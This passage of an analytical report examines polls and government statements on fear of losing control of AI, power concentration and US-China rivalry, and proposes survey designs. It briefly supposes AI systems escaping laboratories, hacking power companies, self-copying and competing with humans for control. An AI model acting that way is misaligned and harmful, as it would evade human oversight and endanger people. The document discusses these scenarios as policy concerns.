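Even the 73% can include people who do not fear loss of control, because "future AI systems" could also threaten human survival if a terrorist used one to design a virus. Quinnipiac asked the same people which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. At least 40% of the sample (73 − 33) were therefore concerned about human survival but did not name autonomous agents as the greater worry. Some of them may fear both, since they had to pick one.

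Outcomes short of extinction might not be severe enough to count as catastrophes. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, describes Elon Musk's prediction that AI will soon make work optional and money unnecessary, and compares people in that future to pet labradors of a superintelligence that makes every important decision. Dessewffy plainly finds this unappealing, but someone who hates their job might welcome it. Pollsters would have to describe several kinds of lost control and ask about each to find out which ones people consider disastrous.

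### Support for stopping superintelligence

Poll questions about bans measure what people would do about the danger. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The finding is about companies, so some of these voters might accept a government laboratory doing the same work. Their objection would then be to who held the technology.

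Fewer Americans want to stop AI development in general than oppose superintelligence. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These results don't contradict majority opposition to superintelligence, since a voter can oppose it and still want better software for reading X-rays. Quoting any single figure as support for a ban can mislead, because the AI Policy Institute's proposed ban won 63% or 21% depending on the alternative offered.

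Opinion on slowing down AI is similar across the six countries in Politico's poll. In each country, 45% to 51% of respondents thought AI had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks, while 31% to 40% wanted more powerful models for their potential benefits. The United States has the most to lose from a slowdown, yet Americans' answers were within 6 points of those in every other country. Dessewffy interprets a separate nine-country survey in much the same way, as a demand for rules rather than bans.

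### Whether the fear extends beyond the West

All six countries in Politico's poll are Western, and none is a rival of the United States in AI, so agreement among them cannot show that Americans and Chinese share a fear. In the Tsinghua survey, 30% of Chinese respondents rated uncontrolled AI a high threat, but they were rating threats to China on a five-point scale, so that figure cannot be meaningfully compared with Quinnipiac's 73%. Jungherr and colleagues presented one statement about existential threats to people in nine countries, including China and the United States, but their study is about support for military AI, not which public is more afraid.

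Lau and Nugroho write that no standardised global data exist yet on how people think about AI. They add that a question that is clear in one country could confuse people in another, which helps explain the lack of comparable data. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup runs for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, has asked people in more than 100 countries whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Respondents who expect harm could be thinking of anything from unemployment to extinction.

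The international surveys do show a difference between richer and poorer countries. GZERO Media reports that in Public First's poll, people in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, followed by those in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Pew's 2026 survey, which Lippert presents, also found concern especially widespread in high-income countries. In the Ipsos data that Stanford HAI reproduces, Chinese and Indonesian respondents were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half of them were nervous.

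These differences don't imply that Nigerians or Chinese people would mind extinction less. A trader in Lagos who expects AI to help her business can still regard an uncontrollable AI system as a disaster, but she may think about it less often or consider it less likely. The differences also may not last. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase anywhere, while excitement rose by only 2.

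### Whether it matters who loses control

Pollsters who ask about extinction do not specify who built the AI, but extinction would be equally bad whoever did. The fear of extinction therefore probably passes the neutrality test, although the evidence for this is mostly common sense rather than polling.

Two publics that fear the same catastrophe may still disagree about who is more likely to cause it. Many Americans might suspect Chinese laboratories of carelessness, and many Chinese might suspect American ones of cutting corners to stay ahead. Each public would then want the other side to stop first.

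Pollsters could check this by telling a random half of respondents that an AI system had escaped from an American laboratory and the other half that it had escaped from a Chinese one. They would then ask everyone how bad the result would be and how likely such an escape was. If the two groups differed only on likelihood, that would suggest that people fear the escape equally whichever country is responsible, but think one country more likely to cause it.

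### Whether high concern is just talk

People can easily tell an interviewer that the end of humanity worries them, so the 73% figure could reflect only a reluctance to sound indifferent to their own extinction. Rankings are a stricter test because choosing one issue means leaving out another.

The Argument's poll provides the best evidence for the sceptic. In it, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely and did not list AI, about 2% did both, and the other 4% who listed AI did not think extinction likely. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction listed AI (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes both figures rough, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter listed it as a top issue.

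The poll's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". A nurse whose rent has gone up might list prices and healthcare because she has only two choices and thinks Congress can act on those issues this year. She might also believe that nobody can stop AI. Or, as a sceptic would argue, she might not really believe what she told the pollster about extinction. Asking people why they left AI off their list would help separate these reasons.

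Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, suggests that the danger stays theoretical to people until they see effects in their own lives. Jain compares it with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If Jain is right, a low ranking in 2026 is a poor guide to how people would rank the danger after a serious accident.

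The evidence on how fast opinion moves is mixed. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports rising worry in Britain around the time of a series of public warnings. In the United States, Quinnipiac found that 55% of adults in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Warnings about rogue AI agents between the two polls had no visible effect on the answers, though people may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about how AI will affect their daily lives.

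AI ranked much higher in Public First's poll, where just over a third of respondents across the 15 countries put AI development among their top concerns. According to GZERO Media, that was ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The figure is far above 6%, but the two questions differed in almost every way. Public First asked about the next five years, and respondents could take "AI development" to mean losing their jobs. Its poll was also about AI, so respondents would already have had the subject in mind if other AI questions came before the ranking.

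Ipsos' *What Worries the World* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the top national concern was inflation in the United States (45%), Canada (51%) and Singapore (63%), crime in Mexico (59%) and Sweden (55%), and unemployment in South Africa (65%) and India (46%). Even on Public First's generous measure, AI as a whole would not rank first in any of these countries, unless opinion in one of them is far from the 15-country figure. Fear of losing control of AI can account for only part of the concern that Public First measured.

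Even when pollsters ask only about technology, fewer people worry about extinction than about more familiar harms. In YouGov's American survey, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development, compared with 41% about the end of the human race. Morning Consult found that more Americans worried about misinformation, lost jobs and data privacy than about risks to human civilisation. In Australia, Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) lists jobs, privacy and criminal misuse as the top concerns. The campaign wants stricter rules, so it had no obvious reason to play down more dramatic fears.

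Open-ended questions don't suggest specific fears to respondents, though an interview about AI still prompts them to some extent. YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask people in the United Kingdom to discuss the technology in their own words, and reports that 32% raised misuse and harm. One man began with criminals who might clone a child's voice to frighten a parent, then added that he was "also concerned about the potential loss of control". Others may typically raise these fears in the same order, because people can picture a fake phone call from their daughter more easily than a machine that nobody can switch off.

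GZERO Media lists loss of human control over advanced systems among the most common concerns of Public First's respondents, along with lost jobs and misuse. Many people therefore seem to think of the idea themselves, rather than merely agreeing when a pollster suggests it. On the present evidence, though, loss of control fails the priority test in the United States, and it would probably fail in most other countries too. That result reflects how urgent people consider the risk more than how severe they think it would be, as does nuclear war's low rank in the Tsinghua survey.

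### Power concentration and the missing name

Power concentration is harder to test, because people cannot say how bad it would be until they know who would hold the power. YouGov found 76% of Americans concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance, and Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but neither question described lasting control over everyone else. Quinnipiac also compared humans with autonomous agents as the culprit, but it did not specify which humans, so the 52% who chose humans could have been thinking of hackers, the Chinese army or the president. Morning Consult named different holders, including the federal government and AI companies, but it asked how much people trusted them to use AI responsibly, not how bad it would be if they took control.

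To separate actor-neutral from actor-dependent fear, a pollster has to keep the outcome fixed and change only who gains the power. The question might read: "Suppose that ___ used AI to gain permanent control over every other government. Would this be a disaster?" The pollster would fill the blank with the respondent's own government for some people, a rival government for others and a private company for the rest. The question would have to say that the company was independent of any government, because many people would otherwise treat a Chinese company as part of the Chinese state.

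Polls need to ask about more than one possible holder of permanent control. Let *n* be the percentage of people who object to permanent control by anyone, and *d* the percentage who object only if the rival has it. When asked about the rival, *n* + *d* percent will object, and better sampling cannot separate the two groups. When asked about their own government, only *n* percent will object, so the difference between the two results is *d*.

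A third group, *h*, fear their own government but not the rival. They may be numerous in a country like Greece, where people trust the United States and China with AI more than they trust their own country. The share who say they fear their own government is then *n* + *h*, and the difference becomes *d* − *h*. If *d* and *h* were both 20%, the difference would be zero and everyone would look neutral. Asking each person about both holders would solve this, although some people would adjust their second answer to match their first. The safest design would be to ask everyone both questions in random order and compare the first answers separately.

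Such a survey is feasible, even in China. Gallego and colleagues ran an experiment with respondents in the United States and China that varied who proposed an AI treaty, with both countries among the possible proposers. Asking about a takeover instead of a treaty would be more sensitive, especially if Chinese respondents had to judge Beijing, but the method would be the same.

### Two invented countries

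Suppose that Arland and Belmar are the only countries developing advanced AI. In each, 60% of people tell pollsters that they fear "foreign AI dominance". A newspaper reports that the two publics share a fear. The table shows two situations in which the poll would produce exactly these figures:

| Situation | Respondents in | Fear "foreign AI dominance" | Fear dominance by Arland | Fear dominance by Belmar |
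|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | Arland | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full agreement | Belmar | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Complete disagreement | Arland | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Complete disagreement | Belmar | 60% | 60% | 0% |

Under full agreement, *n* is 60% and *d* is zero in both countries. A majority in each would welcome a treaty that stopped either country from dominating, and people in Arland would want inspectors in their own laboratories as well as in Belmar's. Under complete disagreement, *n* is zero and *d* is 60%. The people who are afraid in each country want the other country to stop, and each country's attempt to protect itself frightens the other.

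The newspaper cannot tell from the 60% which situation it is describing. To settle this, the pollster has to ask people about their own country, since neither a bigger sample nor a better translation of "foreign" would help.

If both publics feared only a third country, a powerful neighbour called Corvia, they would agree about whom to stop, but their fear would still be actor-dependent. They might ally against Corvia, then fall out over AI once Corvia was no longer a threat. Agreement between two publics is therefore weaker evidence that they fear the same catastrophe when both have the same rival, as Americans and many of their allies do.

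Real countries are bound to fall between these extremes. The closest matches for *n* and *d* in existing polls are probably the Americans who distrust both their own country and China to regulate AI (at least 23%) and those who trust their own country but distrust China (at least 20%). But distrusting a country to regulate AI is very different from fearing permanent control.

### A rival's dominance

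A rival's dominance is a form of power concentration in which a particular rival holds the power. A fear of it that passed the neutrality test would therefore be a fear of power concentration in general. For example, if Americans also dreaded permanent American control over China, their fear would not be about China in particular.

It also has trouble with the severity test. Even if every American regarded Chinese dominance as a disaster and every Chinese person regarded American dominance as one, the two publics would be rating different outcomes. They could both call the same outcome disastrous only if a good number of people on one side dreaded their own country's victory. Existing surveys suggest that many do not. About four in ten Chinese adults want China to be the dominant leader in the world, though the question was not about AI.

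In the Tsinghua survey, twice as many people saw a high threat in competition with the United States as in uncontrolled AI. Across Public First's 15 countries, more people put AI development among their top concerns than geopolitical rivalries. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, Americans said that keeping AI under human control mattered more than competing with China. If these differences are real, people in China worry more about their country's rival than about AI, while the reverse is true elsewhere.

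That conclusion is tentative because the questionnaires were so different. Tsinghua asked specifically about uncontrolled AI, whereas Public First's "AI development" also covers jobs, which would raise its ranking. In the Chinese survey, competition with the United States would also rank higher because it covers tariffs and Taiwan.

Even among Donald Trump's voters, who might be expected to put their country first, fear of a rival does not clearly outweigh fear of AI. According to Vesti.az, 44% of them in the Politico poll wanted to slow AI development, while 40% said that the United States should not fall behind other countries even if this meant additional risk. The gap is so narrow that a small change in the question's wording could reverse the order.

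People outside the United States and China may not judge AI dominance neutrally, even though neither leading country is their own. A French woman who objects to American and Chinese dominance could still be comfortable with a European AI system that no other country could resist. To learn whether she fears dominance itself or only foreign dominance, a pollster would also have to ask her about a dominant European system.

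## Whether governments leave out a danger that their publics recognise

The contest over AI could lead governments to overlook a danger that ordinary people see. The argument that they do has three steps:

1. Publics in rival countries regard some AI outcome as a catastrophe whoever causes it.
2. Their governments treat mainly a rival's victory as the catastrophe.
3. So the publics share a category of danger that their governments do not.

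Loss of control over AI is the best candidate for a catastrophe that publics in different countries would all fear. Most people would probably think it equally bad whichever country's AI escaped human control, although few rank it above prices or crime as a concern.

Even if the claims about publics and governments are both true, it does not follow that governments leave out a danger that their publics recognise. In this argument, voters count as recognising the danger if they agree that losing control of AI would be terrible, but a government counts as missing it if it worries more about a rival. By that stricter standard, a voter who fears losing control of AI but worries more about paying the rent would also be missing the danger. A fair comparison requires knowing whether each group sees loss of control as a danger at all, and whether it would put avoiding that danger ahead of beating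 a rival.

### The American position

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by RAND, the White House said it wanted to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This is close to AI dominance in the strict sense, since a country whose lead nobody can challenge could impose its will on others even if it did not set out to.

President Trump repeated the aim in July 2026. He told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). He accepted that AI needs some guardrails but wanted "as little as possible". IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026) reports that three weeks later, at an event about electricity for data centres, he said "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win, period". Seth and Quaggin add that he spoke of America's goal to "dominate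 the future".

If the winner in AI wins everything else as well, power will be concentrated in the winner's hands. Trump treats that as a reason for the United States to win rather than as something to prevent, so his fear depends on who wins.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". This is the best evidence that the American government leaves the danger out, because Trump denied the danger as well as ranking it below the AI race. But he also argued that winning the race would help deal with the technology's risks. People can believe that humans might lose control of AI and still want to race if they think their own side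 would build it more carefully.

Other American leaders do talk about losing control. ABC News quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as wanting safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", though he also called losing the lead to China a national security threat. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even the AI Action Plan proposes research into controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. American officials other than Trump mostly seem to recognise the danger, but the administration gives priority to staying ahead of China.

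### The Chinese position

Chinese officials object to dominance in general terms. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, and said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. The obvious target is the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but the objection to monopolies would apply equally to a Chinese one.

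The same document called for AI to remain under human control, and President Xi Jinping still says so. In a speech published by Xinhua, the state news agency, he asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

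Chinese regulators have also described the danger. In September 2024, a national standards committee published a safety framework that included the possibility of future AI systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and competing with humans for control.

The Chinese government therefore recognises possible catastrophes other than an American victory, but it is harder to know how much it would give up to avoid losing control of AI. China has aimed since 2017 to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents and smart devices to be in use almost everywhere by 2030. Calling for joint restraint is also easier for a country that is behind, because the leader would give up more of its advantage in a joint slowdown. A better test of Chinese priorities would be whether Beijing delayed a Chinese model that it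 could not show to be safe.

### The European position

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, went further than Trump or Xi. In her annual address on 16 September 2026, she noted that the chiefs of leading AI companies wanted a slowdown in work on self-improving systems. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, 2026). She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

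The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) commits it only to bringing the leading laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". A company that sped up again would break no promise to the EU. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still has no clear red lines. It also has not said what it would do if nobody could show that a system was under human control.

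Europe also gives up little by supporting a slowdown, because most of the laboratories that would have to slow down are American and Chinese. Von der Leyen said that Europe does not need to develop the most advanced models to get the most value from them. A year earlier, she had called a European AI "crucial for our independence", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *New Europe must emerge*.

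The EU's rules, however, are stronger evidence than any speech that it recognises the danger. Its AI Act legally requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. The code names loss of control as one of four risks that companies that follow it must always consider.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

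In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and named problems of control as one possible cause. Governments would have little reason to discuss AI accidents with a rival if they treated only that rival's victory as a catastrophe.

The United States signed the declaration under Joe Biden, so it is weak evidence of what the current administration thinks. In February 2025, under Trump, the United States refused to sign a different declaration at an AI summit in Paris, though China did. That one was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, so the refusal does not show that the administration had stopped worrying about control.

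Trump's summit with Xi in Washington in September 2026 is more informative. It produced two agreements on AI, which the two governments worded differently. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on risks and benefits | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
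| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel between the governments | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the American title for the talks does not mean that they are about machines far more capable than people. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

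The two governments did not agree on any limits on AI development. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

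Fear of losing control of AI is one reason to want such a channel. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and began breaking into power companies abroad, American engineers would want to know how it worked. Rivalry is another reason, because without a warning Washington might mistake the accident for a Chinese attack. Bessent gave both reasons when he said the talks would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

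Some observers have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Both governments plainly regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe whoever started it, but they kept building weapons and did not sign their first treaty limiting long-range missiles until 1972. A hotline is therefore good evidence that two rivals recognise a shared danger, but not that they will accept limits to avoid it.

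The Shenzhen meeting in November followed the same pattern. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, so the agreement's exact terms are uncertain.

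Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The administration seems willing to cooperate on safety as long as this doesn't slow American companies down.

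### How the views of experts differ from the public's

Politicians take much of their advice on AI from experts, so a gap between experts and the public could become a gap between government and public. In 2024, Pew put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found mainly among authors and speakers at AI conferences. It published the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025):

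| View | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 47% | 11% | 36 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 15% | 51% | 36 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% | 25 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 53% | 62% | 9 |
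| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | 4 |
| More worried that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | 58% | 2 |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public about what AI will do, but almost as likely to want more regulation. A government that listened only to these experts might underestimate how uneasy people are, but it would not conclude that AI needs fewer rules. The expert sample was not random, and experts who enjoy their work may have been more willing to answer.

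None of these questions was about losing control or beating China, and AI experts are not officials. A pollster could test this directly by asking members of Congress and their staff the recent Associated Press–NORC question about priorities, which covered both human control and competition with China. The pollster should also ask them to guess how voters answered. In 2018, the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron reported that American state politicians of both parties thought their voters were considerably more conservative than those voters actually were. Politicians who similarly overestimate how much voters want to beat China could neglect loss of control while believing that they are following public opinion.

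### Whether leaders follow opinion on AI or shape it

RAND concluded in 2025 that American opinion and policy were "in sync", and most Americans want their country to lead in AI. Politicians who talk about winning may therefore be reflecting public opinion rather than ignoring it. But Americans' behaviour is less competitive than their survey answers. RAND notes that the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores after its release in January 2025. A third of American adults also said they used TikTok, despite repeated calls to ban it on security grounds.

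Leaders could also be creating the demand for speed. In the America's New Majority Project poll, support for speed rose after questions about China, and a president can use China to argue for it every week. But Pew's results suggest that Trump has had less success persuading even Republicans that the United States is ahead in AI.

A poll taken only once cannot show whether a president is following voters or persuading them, so researchers would have to interview the same people before and after a major speech. If support for racing changed mainly among the speaker's own voters, that would be evidence that leaders shape opinion.

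### Whether public opinion constrains AI policy

Majorities of Americans were choosing caution over speed by 2024, but the White House still adopted dominance as its aim in July 2025. One likely reason is that few people vote on the issue, so politicians can ignore the majority without losing many votes. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of American voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

AI became a campaign subject in 2026. Before the elections, ABC News described growing alarm in both parties about the farmland, water and electricity that data centres use. Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI safety, children and jobs. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A candidate could campaign on all three of these familiar harms without mentioning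 loss of control.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The online AI publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well. This is weak evidence of what voters wanted, because in such a strong year for Democrats a group's success depended heavily on which party's candidates it had backed. Transformer thought strong AI laws had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign them.

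Public opinion seems to have affected policy most on electricity. The July event at which Trump spoke about winning the race was for a pledge that technology companies would pay for their own power. IANS reports that he presented this as a way to protect households from higher bills. He responded to the complaint about electricity without slowing the building of data centres. Voters could connect that complaint to their own spending, whereas the risk of losing control of AI does not add to their monthly bills.

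In China, people cannot vote the government out, but officials respond to some complaints. In an experiment published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to 2,103 county governments. Officials were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to reply when the writer threatened to organise a protest or to complain to a higher authority.

Facial recognition is an example closer to AI. A law professor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park for requiring face scans, and residents elsewhere objected to scans at the entrances to their homes. China's highest court then ruled in 2021 that property managers had to offer another way to enter. The ruling restrained businesses but not the police. It suggests that Chinese public opinion can change AI policy when people have a specific grievance that is not directed at the government, but so far few people have a specific grievance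 about losing control of AI.

European opinion has more formal routes into policy, through national elections, the European Parliament and the Commission's own Eurobarometer surveys. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) connected people's worries with the "dizzying speed of change and technology". But when she argued for slowing down, she cited company executives rather than citizens, although 80% of Europeans had said in a Eurobarometer survey that they wanted careful regulation.

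Despite that 80%, the Commission also proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry" to deregulate. The proposed delay did not apply to the duties on the most powerful models, so it is better evidence of industry's influence than of indifference to loss of control.

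### Where the gap exists

The US public and government both recognise the danger of losing control of AI, although Trump himself has dismissed it, but they differ on how much priority to give it. In the Associated Press–NORC poll, Americans put human control of AI ahead of competing with China, whereas the administration will accept safety measures only if they do not threaten the American lead. The gap narrows when a poll question presents falling behind as the consequence of caution. Politico's respondents were split on that choice, so a president who refuses to slow AI development unilaterally is not clearly defying the public.

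In China, the available evidence suggests the opposite. People in the Tsinghua survey worried more about competition with the United States than about uncontrolled AI, while Xi regularly calls for human control. Officials also condemn technological monopolies in general, yet many Chinese adults want their country to be the world's dominant leader. The government's stated position is therefore more actor-neutral than many citizens' views. If the Chinese government does leave out a danger that its people recognise, it is more likely to be the state's own use of AI to control them, but pollsters in China have hardly asked about that.

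In Europe, the Commission and the public both favour caution, and the EU's guidance for companies covers loss of control of AI. The 27 member governments may not all agree with von der Leyen. The gap between officials and the public may be wider on dependence on foreign AI, which worries Europeans a great deal. Von der Leyen promises more European computing power, but Europe will still depend on others if it leaves the most advanced models to them.
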